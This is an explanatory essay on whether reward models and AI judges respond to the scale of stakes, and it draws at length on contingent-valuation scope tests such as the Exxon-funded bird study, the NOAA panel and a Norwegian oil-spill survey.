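# Are reward models and AI judges insensitive to the scale of stakes?

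## What does it mean for a score to respond to stakes?

AI systems now do much of the grading of other AI systems' output. One language model writes an answer, another model gives it a score, and developers use the score to train the first model, pick the best of several answers or watch for mistakes. The stakes of these answers vary enormously. A wrong answer may waste one person's afternoon or injure a great many people for years. Economists have argued since the 1980s over whether the prices people state in surveys rise with the amount of the good on offer, and researchers have recently begun to ask the same question about language models.

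In a hypothetical case, a nurse asks an assistant how much of a painkiller to give one patient with failing kidneys. The assistant replies with the standard adult dose and never mentions the kidneys, a careless answer that could harm the patient. An AI judge, which is a language model instructed to grade or compare answers, gives the reply 3 out of 10. In a separate prompt, the nurse asks for a dose that the hospital will give to 1,000 patients with failing kidneys. The assistant gives the same reply, word for word. The judge, whose prompt doesn't mention the first case, gives it 3 again.

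When both answers score 3, the scores alone cannot separate the two mistakes. A hospital that used the scores to decide which answers a pharmacist should check first would find these two tied. But the tie doesn't show that the judge failed to detect the difference in scale. It may have been instructed to score only accuracy, and the answer is exactly as inaccurate for 1,000 patients as for one. Rounding could also hide a small difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a GPT-5 judge that used only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100. Or a request covering 1,000 patients may suggest a hospital with a pharmacist who would catch the error, and that extra safeguard could offset the larger number of patients.

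If the score had moved, the direction would matter too. A careless answer is worse when it affects more patients, so the score of 3 should fall if it changes at all. A judge that added a point to every answer about 1,000 patients would be responding to the number in the wrong way.

### Reward models, AI judges and value elicitation

Three kinds of system produce such scores. One is the reward model, which developers train on preferences to give a numerical score to a response to a prompt. The most common design, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adds one small layer to a language model so that it returns a single number for a prompt and response together. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) writes this number as r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response. Developers train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and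 one rejected, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Afterwards the model can score any single response. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, uses ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3, as a baseline.

The meaning of a single score is less clear. Training makes differences between scores predict which response people prefer, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says the absolute value "has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning". If a reward model returns 2.1 for both versions of the dose answer, there is no standard scale for interpreting that number.

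An AI judge needs no special training, only instructions. In pointwise scoring, it grades one response at a time on an absolute scale. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must give its reasoning and then rate the response from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. The same model can do both. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) used Google's Gemini models to grade answers from 0 to 10 in separate prompts, and then to choose between two answers in a single prompt.

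The distinction between judges and reward models has become less clear. *RightDiff* also lists generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a preference, and its experiments include a small model trained on preferences derived from GPT-4o's pointwise grades. A judge's score can therefore become a training signal. Pointwise scoring is also the most widely used pattern among reward models, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), so a great many scores come from systems that are given only one case at a time.

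Unlike the other methods, value elicitation has no answer to grade. A researcher describes outcomes to a model and asks for prices, ratings or choices. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from –50 to +50. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered models between €0.10 and €1,000 to put up with an inconvenience and recorded how often they accepted. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether models' choices across many scenarios fit a single consistent utility function, which places every outcome on one scale of value.

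### Stakes, scope and the scope test

The stakes of a case are the gains or harms that depend on it, and they have three dimensions: how large the gain or harm is to each party, how long it lasts, and how many parties it affects. The wrong painkiller dose could cause nausea or kidney failure, for a night or for the rest of a life, in one patient or in 1,000. The invented case varies only the number of patients because real requests tend to mix the three dimensions. A mass poisoning affects more people than an upset stomach does, and the harm to each of them is worse and lasts longer. If a score differed between questions about the two, we couldn't tell which dimension caused the difference.

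Scope is narrower than stakes. It is the quantity or extent of the good or harm being valued. In a scope test, researchers change the scope, hold everything else fixed and check whether the stated value changes. The idea comes from contingent valuation, a survey method in which respondents state what they would pay for a good that has no market price, such as clean water in a distant lake. A respondent's willingness to pay is the most they would give up to obtain the good or to prevent a harm.

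Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, separates two forms of the test. An external scope test shows different scopes to different respondents, and an internal scope test shows several scopes to the same respondent. Economic theory puts the same restriction on both, namely that people should not offer less for more of something they want. The two dose prompts make up an external test. For a reward model, the quantity of interest would be

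r(x₁₀₀₀, y) − r(x₁, y),

where x₁₀₀₀ and x₁ are prompts that differ only in the number of patients and y is the careless answer. A difference of zero is the reward model's version of the two 3s.

Psychologists draw the same distinction between joint evaluation, in which a person compares two or more options, and single evaluation, in which a person judges one option alone. What Marks and Vollberg call "single" evaluation is called "separate" evaluation in Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. People sometimes rank the same two options one way in joint evaluation and the opposite way in single evaluation, so a system's behaviour in one mode is weak evidence of its behaviour in the other.

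An internal scope test puts two cases of different scale side by side, while pairwise comparison usually puts two responses to the same case side by side. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the pairwise setting as one where the judge compares two candidate responses to the same instruction, so both responses concern the same patients. A judge could repeatedly choose the careful dose answer over the careless one without ever comparing one patient with 1,000. The same is true of the preference pairs used to train reward models. An internal scope test on a judge therefore needs a prompt that contains both cases. An ordinary reward model has no natural place for a second case, because it takes one prompt and one response and returns one number.

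### Why a separate prompt is like a separate respondent

A person who is asked about one patient on Monday and about 1,000 patients on Tuesday may remember the first answer when giving the second. For this reason, Hsee and colleagues reserve the term "pure" separate evaluation for designs in which each person sees only one option. Survey researchers who want an external test therefore have to recruit a second group.

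With a language model, a tester can use a new prompt instead of the second group. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide for its Claude models, states that the interface is stateless by default, so the model sees an earlier conversation only if the developer sends it again. The model that grades the 1,000-patient case therefore doesn't remember grading an earlier one. The guide describes an exception, an optional beta feature that stores a conversation between requests, which a tester would have to leave off.

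Researchers already rely on this correspondence. Marks and Vollberg ran three versions of their rating task: one with each sum of money in its own prompt, one that also added the model's earlier ratings to each new prompt, and one with all the sums in a single list. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) compares human and model reactions to unconventional spelling. It used one setup with a single tweet per prompt and another with two versions of a tweet per prompt, to come closer to what the human participants had seen.

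A model is a better test subject than people in one respect. Two groups of people differ by chance, and Carson notes that tests between groups generally need much larger samples than tests within one group. A tester who sends both dose prompts to the same model avoids these group differences. The model's sampling is still random, but repeating the prompts averages that out with little effort.

The model is also a worse subject than a survey respondent in another way, which is harder to fix. Respondents have incomes, habits and histories before the survey starts, and random assignment spreads these evenly over the groups. A model has only the prompt, and it infers the missing details from that. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, call designs of this type "between-prompt experiments" and test one on 40 grocery products, with prices from zero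 to double the usual level. When the stated price went up, so did the model's guesses about what the customer had paid last time and what a competing product cost, although neither should depend on a price set by the experimenters. As the price increased, simulated demand rose and then fell, whereas about 1,000 human respondents bought less.

The dose prompts carry the same risk. "One patient" may suggest a bedside and "1,000 patients" a hospital protocol with several layers of review, so the prompts may differ in more than the number of patients. Gui and Toubia propose telling the model about the experimental design. This is awkward for a scope test, because a judge that knows the number of patients runs from one to 1,000 can compare its case with the others and no longer evaluates it on its own.

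### Reading the number, responding to it, and whether it should

Three questions hide inside "is the judge sensitive to stakes?", and each calls for different evidence.

A tester can check whether a judge has processed the number of patients in a request by asking it to state that number. Researchers can also look for information about stakes inside a model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B that could often distinguish high-stakes conversations from low-stakes ones, though it did not vary the number of people affected. Information can be present inside a model without affecting the score.

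Only a scope test can settle whether the output changes with the number, and either result can be misread. Carson gives an example of a flat result from respondents who took in every word. One group hears that buying a threatened habitat will save five species, and another hears that it will save two. People in the second group may read the number but not believe it, reasoning that the habitat will protect all five species, and so offer the same amount as the first group.

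A score can also change for reasons other than the stakes. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred from models' choices how much they valued a hotel room's harbour view. A longer description of the view almost doubled that value for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. In *Cash or Comfort?*, switching the prompt from English to another language raised the compensation that models accepted, in some cases a hundredfold. Given effects this large, a judge that scores the 1,000-patient answer a point lower may be reacting to the prompt's length or graver wording rather than to the number of patients.

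Whether a score should change with the stakes depends on what it is supposed to measure, so no experiment can answer that question. Suppose a judge grades the spelling of a message that says "recieve" and "tommorow". The message has two misspellings whether it goes to ten people or to ten thousand, and a judge that marked it down for the larger audience would be making a mistake. A scope test on spelling should therefore show no change in score. The same is largely true of the mathematics grading in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where a judge scores one student's solution against a rubric. A missing step should lose the same marks however much depends on the exam. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026), which applies the validity tests of survey economics to language models, requires answers to respond to what should matter, in the right direction, and "ignore what should not".

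Alexander and Kling also show how the framing of a task can supply the missing "ought". They asked models to vote on water-quality policies as advisers to a household. A person who offers less for a larger clean-up may have odd tastes or a short attention span, but an adviser who tells the household to pay less for a policy that achieves everything another does and more is making a mistake.

Whether the dose judge should respond to the number of patients also depends on its instructions. If it is told to grade helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, as in the sample prompt, it can defensibly give 3 out of 10 both when the answer affects one patient and when it affects 1,000. If it is told to grade how much harm would follow from acting on the answer, a judge that gives the same grade in both cases has left out most of the harm.

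## What happened when surveys varied the scale between respondents?

People in a Toronto telephone survey responded much like the judge that gave the same score to two dose mistakes of very different size. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the survey in 1984 at a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop on contingent valuation. Cummings, Brookshire and Schulze (2017) reproduce his comments in *Valuing Environmental Goods*, a 1986 book whose online copy is dated 2017.

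Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch asked three separate groups of residents whether they would pay an extra tax to keep up the fishing in Ontario's lakes. One group heard about the lakes of the Muskoka region, another about the Haliburton region and the third about the whole province. Kahneman plotted the share of each group that would pay $25, $50, or $100 or more, and the three curves were very similar.

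He used apples and shoes to explain why this was odd. Suppose the same share of customers would pay a given price for 10 pounds of apples as for a pair of shoes. Demand for a package of both should be roughly the sum of the two. It could equal the demand for either one only if apples alone, or shoes alone, were as good as both. Enjoyment of the local fishing didn't explain the pattern, because Toronto residents also offered substantial sums for lakes in British Columbia.

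Kahneman concluded that respondents had answered an easier question, something like "How important is the issue to you?", and that the dollar amounts they gave reflected how strongly they felt. He called this symbolic demand, because a small flag can be as good a symbol as a large one. He also predicted that the amount people would pay to save lives would hardly depend on the number of lives.

He also doubted that respondents had any price in mind, because the share who would accept a $50 tax rise for the lakes ranged from 18% to 64%, depending on the amount the interviewer mentioned first.

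Neither Kahneman's comments nor a 1992 article in which he and Knetsch repeated the finding included a statistical test. Kahneman and Knetsch wrote in the article that people would pay "only slightly" more for all of Ontario than for Muskoka, but Carson later estimated from the graph's curves that they would pay 50% more. Curves can look close even when the averages differ that much. If 20% of one group and 30% of another would pay at every price, the curves are only ten percentage points apart, but the second group's average is 50% higher.

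Both descriptions can be true, since Muskoka is a small part of the province. Whether 50% more money for all of Ontario's lakes is a large or a small response depends on how much more they should be worth than Muskoka's alone, which the graph can't show.

According to Carson, Kahneman also argued that survey researchers had missed the effect because they had asked the same respondents about several levels of scope. Someone who has just priced one lake can see that five should cost more, and can raise the second answer without any clear idea of what either is worth.

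Carson replied with a survey that the economist Michael Hanemann designed for California's water authorities. Respondents valued three successive rises in the level of Mono Lake. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would topple many of the lake's famous limestone towers. Their answers therefore depended on more than the amount of water. But this was an internal test of the same respondents, so it couldn't show how separate groups would have answered.

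### The Exxon Valdez and the bird study

Comparing survey answers from separate groups of respondents became legally important in 1989. That March, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The same year, a US appeals court ruled that the public could claim damages for lost nonuse value wherever someone could measure it reliably. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* defines nonuse value as the value people place on things simply because they exist. Surveys were the only available way to measure it, so a company facing a claim could save a great deal of money by showing that survey answers didn't vary with the size of an injury.

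Exxon paid for the best-known demonstration, by a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a non-profit research organisation. The team published its results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Accounts of Exxon's role differ somewhat. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, writes in a later foreword that the team chose its questions without pressure or guidance from Exxon. William Desvousges recalls that Exxon sent out a list of research ideas, and he thanks its staff for "invaluable guidance and comments on all aspects of the research". He also says that he expected the survey to pass. On the other side, Carson and several colleagues valued the spill's damage for the attorney general of Alaska.

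The team asked about ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States rather than the spill, which aroused strong feelings. Migratory waterfowl land in these ponds and die. A proposed regulation would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and consumers would pay through higher prices for oil products. Respondents stated the most their household would agree to pay each year. The three versions of the questionnaire differed only in the number of birds the netting would save each year: 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

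In May and June 1991, recruiters approached shoppers in two malls in and around Atlanta. Desvousges and colleagues chose the city because it lies outside the birds' flyway, so few respondents would have hunted or watched them. Shoppers filled in the questionnaire themselves in 10 to 12 minutes, and the researchers collected 1,205 questionnaires, about 400 for each version. They then excluded 29% of the answers, including non-numerical replies, zeros from people who objected to the question, amounts above a quarter of the respondent's income, and statistical outliers.

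The remaining 855 answers averaged $80, $78 and $88, from the smallest programme to the largest. The median was $25 in every group, and none of the tests found a significant difference. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that the change in the average from the smallest programme to the largest was between a fall of $21 and a rise of $37. A modest response to scope is therefore possible, but even a $37 rise would be less than half of the $80 average for the smallest programme, while the number of birds increased a hundredfold.

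Carson objected that shopping malls don't encourage careful answers, that the sample was young, and that the respondents' characteristics explained little of what they offered. The questionnaire also described each number of birds as a share of the 8.5 million in the flyway, so a respondent who read only the shares would have seen three small percentages. Using the team's data with the extreme answers trimmed, Carson found a significant rise in offers of about $8 for each percentage point of birds saved. But the trimmed averages didn't rise at every step, and he conceded that the study probably belongs with the evidence for insensitivity.

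David Schkade and John Payne, also with Exxon's support, gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. They too reported no significant effect, but Carson's reanalysis shows that a few very large answers strongly influenced their averages.

| Birds saved each year | Share of the flyway's birds, as worded | Mean offer in the malls | Mean offer when thinking aloud | Same, without the two largest offers |
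|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | $80 | $84 | $54 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | $78 | $62 | $62 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | $88 | $122 | $88 |

The result also depended on the choice of test. Schkade and Payne tested whether the three groups differed in any way. Carson tested the narrower prediction from economic theory, that offers rise with the number of birds, and found a trend significant at the 5% level after taking logarithms of the offers. That test looked only for increases, and the trend would not have been significant at that level in a test that also allowed for decreases.

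In a third Exxon-sponsored experiment, the economists Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman and colleagues asked separate groups to value wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres, and found no difference. Carson and Nicholas Flores related the offers to acreage and found a significant difference. In the same survey, people offered an average of $29 for the largest of these areas alone and $79 for all 57 wilderness areas together, which had about ten times the acreage. Respondents clearly offered more for the larger good, though not nearly in proportion to its size.

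In a second experiment by the same team as the bird study, which has attracted much less attention, about 1,600 people valued response centres that would limit the damage from oil spills. One version of the programme covered only spills below 50,000 gallons, and another added regional centres for larger spills. People were not willing to pay more for the wider programme, whether they named an amount or said yes or no to a stated one.

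Carson objects that the two versions differed in their chance of success, since the centres would prevent 90% of the damage from the smaller spills but only 75% of the damage from the larger ones. But the wider programme included everything in the narrower one, so as described it was still worth more. The objection holds only if the 75% figure made respondents doubt the whole scheme.

### Moral satisfaction and the order of questions

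In their 1992 article, Kahneman and Knetsch redescribed symbolic demand as willingness to pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. They argued that these surveys measure this willingness, not the economic value of the good. They borrowed the term "warm glow" from the economist James Andreoni, who had used it for the private pleasure of giving. If saving 2,000 birds and saving 200,000 birds produce the same glow, people will offer the same amount for both.

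Economists mostly replied that people's motives were not their concern. If a person would really pay $80 for the birds, then the birds are worth $80 to that person, whether the reason is love of ducks or a wish to feel virtuous. Glenn Harrison argued that the moral satisfaction account ruled out no observable behaviour. Carson notes that Kahneman and Knetsch also allowed differences in moral satisfaction to produce differences in payment. Their theory can therefore accommodate offers that rise with scale as easily as offers that stay flat.

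This reply supports treating the $80 as a real value but doesn't explain why it stays the same for a hundred times as many birds. A government still can't use the answers to tell whether a larger programme is worth its extra cost. What we call the $80 matters less than the pattern in the answers, and Carson argues that the 1992 article confused two patterns, only one of which concerns scope.

He separates them with three nested goods, where A contains B and B contains C. In the article, A was a broad package of environmental services, B was better preparation for disasters, and C was rescue equipment and personnel. Three groups of 66 to 78 people started at different points. Group I valued A, then B as part of A, then C as part of B. Group II started with B, and Group III valued only C. The table gives the average offers.

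| Good | Group I | Group II | Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: environmental services | $135.91 | | |
| B: disaster preparedness | $29.06 | $151.60 | |
| C: rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 | $74.65 | $122.64 |

Rescue equipment was worth $123 to people who valued it first, $75 to people who valued it second and $14 to those who reached it third. This looks damning, and it is the result that gave the article its term "embedding". But it is a test of sequence. Writing the position in the sequence as a subscript, the comparison is

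C₃ ≤ C₂ ≤ C₁.

Standard economic theory predicts this order, though not necessarily the size of the differences, if the goods can partly replace one another and people want more of each as they grow richer. By the time respondents reach the third good, they have already committed money to the first two and need the third less.

The scope test compares the first answer of each group, along the diagonal of the table:

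A₁ ≥ B₁ ≥ C₁.

Carson calls this a test of component sensitivity, and it is the external scope test from the previous section. The averages were $136, $152 and $123. The first difference is in the wrong direction, since people offered less for the whole package than for one part of it. Carson attributes this to the description, because nothing Group I heard about environmental services would have suggested that they included disaster preparedness. The second difference is in the right direction. However, the groups were so small that these averages are weak evidence for either side.

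Both formulas also allow equality, so a person who gets no benefit from the extra part of a larger good can offer the same amount for the larger and smaller goods without breaking any rule. A flat result is a violation only if we also assume that more of the good always brings some benefit. That assumption is easy to accept for birds but harder for a tenth copy of the same leaflet about them.

### What the panel required and what Carson counted

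Because large claims depended on these surveys, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration asked a panel of experts, chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether they were reliable enough to use. According to Carson, several of the critics, including Kahneman, testified before the panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies. The panel's 1993 report mentioned the bird study and, as Desvousges recalls, required any survey of nonuse values to pass a scope test with independent samples. If the stated values didn't rise with the size of the injury, the survey's validity was in doubt. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, point out that many readers took this as a demand for statistical significance, a reading the panel corrected in a later addendum.

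The requirement put the burden on whoever ran the survey. The two camps disagreed about whether surveys could generally meet it, and even about how many tests had been done. Diamond and Hausman wrote in 1994 that the studies by Kahneman and by Exxon's researchers were the only quantitative tests they knew of. Carson searched the literature and listed more than 30 tests that used separate groups.

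His list included only studies that found a significant effect of scope, at the 10% level or better. They covered goods as different as wetlands, waiting times for hospital treatment and pesticide on grapefruit. In 19 of them, nonuse value probably made up a substantial part of the total value. One study, by Timothy McDaniels, varied how many car-accident deaths a measure would prevent, so its result is direct evidence against the strong form of Kahneman's prediction about lives.

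The list disproves the claim that surveys always ignore scope, but we can't calculate from it how often they do, because Carson puts the failures at "only a handful" without listing or counting them. Two of the entries are his reanalyses of Exxon's data, and he was an author of several others. Some of the successes were partial: a few studies found an effect with one way of asking for the amount and none with another. A pilot survey about contaminated fish found no effect, and a clearer questionnaire then found one. This may show that good design fixes the problem, or that researchers who expect an effect keep revising until they find it.

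Carson adds some indirect evidence. Average answers range from 65 cents for a fishery plan to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment, whereas they would hardly vary between surveys if people always named a conventional amount for a good cause. He also cites 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from behaviour, such as spending on travel to a park. The two sets of values correlate at between 0.83 and 0.98. These figures are reassuring about surveys in general, but they are weaker evidence about scope, because people could value different goods differently and still give the same answer for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

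Carson makes a similar argument from question wording. In an experiment by Stanley Payne, 82% of people agreed that something "should" be done to make medical bills easier to pay, but only 63% agreed that something "might" be done. Carson takes this as a sign that respondents read closely. They do respond to words, as do the language models that valued a hotel view more highly after a longer description, but these findings don't show whether either responds to numbers.

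### Thirteen ways to get a flat answer

By 2020 researchers wanted to know why the answers in a particular survey had not varied with scope, and few still argued that answers always or never do. Lopes and Kipperberg collected 13 explanations for such results from the literature and sorted them into four families.

| Family | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Consumer theory | Each extra unit brings less benefit; some reasonable preferences respond only weakly to scope; bought goods are poor substitutes for the environmental good; most of the household's budget is already committed |
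| People's relation to the good | Lack of experience or knowledge of it; differences in what people want |
| Survey design and estimation | Poor design in general; misunderstanding of the good; choice of which answers to discard; assumed statistical distribution; small samples |
| Behavioural economics | Warm glow; preferences that reverse with the way of asking |

Under consumer theory, a survey can be sound even if it finds that people would pay the same amount at different scales. One study of giant pandas found that people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat but almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200. A sound survey that compared two very large reserves would then find no difference in what people would pay.

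A survey can miss a real response to scale because its sample is small or because people want different things. Some people want more wolves and others want fewer, so a larger wolf population might raise half the offers, lower the other half and leave the average unchanged. Warm glow is the only explanation in which people notice and understand the larger good but still pay for the satisfaction of giving, which doesn't grow with it.

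Misunderstanding of the good is the explanation that survey designers can do most about. Robert Mitchell and Carson described four forms of it in earlier work.

In part-whole bias, people value a larger or smaller good than the one the researcher meant. A Toronto resident who hears a brief question about the Muskoka lakes may think of Ontario's lakes in general and price those instead. The group asked about all of Ontario's lakes is then pricing the same thing.

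Metric bias arises when respondents measure a good on a different scale from the survey's, usually a coarser one. The bird study is a likely example, because someone who thinks in percentages will see "much less than 1 percent" and "less than 1 percent" as practically the same, although the second figure stands for ten times as many birds.

People can also respond to a label instead of the amount, which is called symbolic bias. In a study of forest biodiversity, people's offers depended less on the extent of protection when the survey called the forest a "natural park". People presumably took the name to mean that the forest was worth protecting, whatever its size.

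Probability-of-provision bias occurs when people value a programme less because they doubt it will deliver. It can lead them to value a large programme less than a smaller one they trust more. In a Kentucky survey, people offered to pay less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than to preserve 75% of them. Richard Ready, who ran the survey, thought they didn't believe the complete plan would work.

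The AI judge that assumes a pharmacist will catch the dose mistake adjusts the stated scale by an unstated probability, much as the Kentucky respondents did.

### Four oil spills in Arctic Norway

Lopes and Kipperberg then tested ten of the explanations in their own survey. In April 2013 they asked 1,400 members of a Norwegian web panel about the Lofoten islands. They told respondents that a ship accident would certainly cause an oil spill there within ten years unless the country took extra precautions. Each respondent read about one of four spills and saw a table of the damage it would do to birds, seals, coastline and seafood. The small spill would soil 5 kilometres of coast and the very large one 400. Respondents said yes or no to an annual tax increase of between 100 and 2,500 Norwegian kroner (NOK).

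The estimated willingness to pay rose with each increase in spill size, from NOK 1,086 for the small spill to 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 for the very large one. The lowest and highest amounts were about $116 and $200 at the exchange rate of early 2020. The difference between the small and very large spills was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but a test across all four sizes found no significant difference (p = 0.14), partly because the two middle groups had only 200 people each, compared with 500 in each of the other two.

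The most informative control was for how likely respondents thought the spill was. Although they were told that it was certain, on average they put the chance of a small spill at 54% and that of a very large one at 27%. Anyone who thinks the worse accident is half as likely has a good reason to offer less. When the researchers adjusted the willingness-to-pay estimates so that every spill had the same perceived probability, the range widened to between NOK 1,020 and NOK 2,394, and the test across all four sizes came closer to significance (p = 0.09).

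Allowing for diminishing benefits also helped (p = 0.07), but in a different way. The researchers replaced the four separate spill sizes with a single curve based on the logarithm of the soiled coastline. The estimated amounts hardly changed, but the test became more powerful because it had only one slope to estimate.

Other controls changed how much people would pay without making the answers clearly more responsive to scale. People who had visited the islands offered more for every spill, as did people who believed the survey would affect policy. Controlling for warm glow lowered all four amounts, to between NOK 689 and NOK 1,485. The amount for the very large spill was then 2.2 times the amount for the small one, up from 1.7 times, but the statistical evidence of a response to scale was no stronger. Income and earlier experience of oil spills also made little difference to how much the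 answers varied with scale.

The data also support a less favourable reading. Before running any of these tests, the researchers dropped a quarter of the respondents for giving only invalid reasons for their vote. One of these reasons was that the household would pay for any good environmental purpose, which is close to a definition of warm glow. Removing those people makes a scope effect easier to find, and when Lopes and Kipperberg put them back, the evidence for one weakened in both tests.

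The main estimates also assume that willingness to pay follows a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the four amounts were NOK 1,141, 1,138, 1,124 and 1,327. The first three are nearly equal, so the whole increase comes from the very large spill. An eightyfold increase in soiled coastline therefore raised willingness to pay by 72% with the assumption and 16% without it.

Lopes and Kipperberg suggest that the nearly flat line may reflect what Norwegians really think. Lofoten is a national treasure, and once oil has reached it, the number of kilometres affected may not matter much to them. If that is right, nobody can call the flat line a failure without first saying how steep it should have been.

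## How much should a valuation rise with scale?

Tests of statistical significance show whether chance could plausibly explain a difference between groups, but they don't determine how steep that line should be. Their results also depend on how many people took part. In the bird study, respondents offered $8 more on average to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000, and chance could easily explain the gap. If the researchers had surveyed about 13 times as many people and found the same averages, the difference would have been significant and the survey would have passed its scope test, even though people offered only 10% more for a hundred times as many birds.

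Small samples cause the opposite error. With 40 people in each group and answers as varied as those in the bird study, a survey would miss a true doubling of the average offer about half the time.

Four members of the panel that had made scope tests a requirement raised this problem in a 1994 addendum. Lopes and Kipperberg quote their complaint that any purely statistical definition of sensitivity "depends (foolishly) on the sample size". The panel's original report had listed "inadequate responsiveness" to the scale of the damage among the faults that make a survey unreliable. In the addendum, the four members instead condemned surveys whose estimates are "implausibly unresponsive" to that scale. This standard concerns the size of the response, and economists have disagreed ever since about how large it should be.

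*Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) reported the first survey that followed the panel's guidelines and included a scope test. Interviewers asked 1,857 Californians about a plan to speed up the recovery of two bird and two fish species from chemical pollution by 45 years. They asked another 953 about a plan that would speed up the recovery of only the two fish species, by 10 years. People were willing to pay less for the smaller plan, so the survey passed the scope test. But the plans differed in both species and years, which have no common scale, so it is hard to say whether the difference in willingness to pay was large enough.

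Counting passes and failures doesn't help much either, because the result can depend on which models a paper reports. William Desvousges, who had worked on the bird study, later reviewed published scope tests with two colleagues and found that only a little more than a third passed. The economist John Whitehead explains in *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024) that one of his own papers counted as a pass. Its original manuscript also included models in which scope had no significant effect, but he cut them after the journal's editor agreed with a referee that they were pointless. Another of his papers kept such models, so it counted as "mixed".

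### Scope elasticity

Economists can measure the size of a response with the scope elasticity, which is the percentage change in stated value for a 1% change in scope. For two levels of scope, S₁ and S₂, the formula is

ε = [ln(WTP₂) − ln(WTP₁)] / [ln(S₂) − ln(S₁)].

For the bird study this gives

ε = ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095 / 4.605 ≈ 0.02.

An elasticity of 0 means offers do not change with the amount of the good, and an elasticity of 1 means they rise in proportion to it. If the elasticity is ε, a hundredfold increase in scope multiplies the offer by 100 to the power ε.

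| Scope elasticity | Effect of a hundredfold increase | Offer for 200,000 birds, if 2,000 are worth $80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (the bird study) | 1.1 times | $88 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | $201 |
| 0.5 | 10 times | $800 |
| 1 | 100 times | $8,000 |

Sampling error doesn't explain the low elasticity in the bird study. Even if the true rise were $37, the top of the plausible range, the elasticity would be only about 0.08.

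The elasticity constrains only the ratio between two offers, so offers can be proportional without reaching the $8,000 a year in the last row of the table, which nobody expects a household to pay for waterfowl. If $88 is the right amount for 200,000 birds, a proportional offer for 2,000 birds would be 88 cents, which isn't absurd.

Economic theory sets very loose limits on how much a valuation should rise with scale. According to Lopes and Kipperberg, the economists Amiran and Hagen argue that any elasticity between 0 and 1 is consistent with textbook assumptions about consumers. They also prove that some well-behaved preferences can produce a response arbitrarily close to zero. By that standard, the bird study's elasticity of 0.02 is consistent with theory.

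Whitehead's *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (2016) proposed the elasticity as a practical measure of whether a response is large enough to matter. He simulated the range of elasticities that simple models of willingness to pay would produce, and found that estimates from several real surveys fell within it. Lopes and Kipperberg describe his standard as an elasticity statistically significantly above zero. That standard again depends on sample size, because a survey with enough respondents could meet it with an elasticity of 0.02.

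James Burrows and colleagues suggested stricter thresholds of 0.2 or 0.5 in a 2017 book on contingent valuation. Whitehead argues in his 2024 *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* that these thresholds have no objective justification. He is right that they are arbitrary, but with a threshold of zero, responses that almost anyone would call implausibly weak still pass.

The thresholds also mean little unless their users agree on a formula. Lopes and Kipperberg used a different one, the arc elasticity, which measures each change against the average of its two end points:

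E = [(WTP₂ − WTP₁) / (S₂ − S₁)] × [average S / average WTP].

For the smallest and largest spills in the Lofoten survey, the arc elasticity formula gives 0.27. The logarithmic formula gives 0.12 for the same amounts, so the survey meets the 0.2 threshold only under the arc formula. The two formulas nearly agree for small changes in scope but diverge for large ones. When scope grows a hundredfold, offers must rise by only 49% to reach an arc elasticity of 0.2, but by 151% to reach a logarithmic elasticity of 0.2.

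### Do the parts add up to the whole?

An elasticity has to be compared with some outside standard. The adding-up test takes its standard from the respondents' own answers. To run it on a programme that would clean up two lakes, A and B, a researcher would:

1. ask one group what they would pay to clean up lake A;
2. tell another group that they have already paid for lake A's clean-up, and ask what they would pay to clean up lake B as well;
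3. ask a third group what they would pay to clean up both lakes;
4. check whether the first two averages add up to the third.

In symbols, the test is

WTP(A) + WTP(B, given A) = WTP(A and B).

The words "given A" matter because without them, consistent people can fail the test. Suppose people would pay $60 to clean either lake alone, but only $30 to clean a second lake once the first is clean. Cleaning both is then worth $90 to them. If the second group doesn't know that lake A is already clean, its members will offer $60 for lake B, and the parts will add up to $120 instead of $90.

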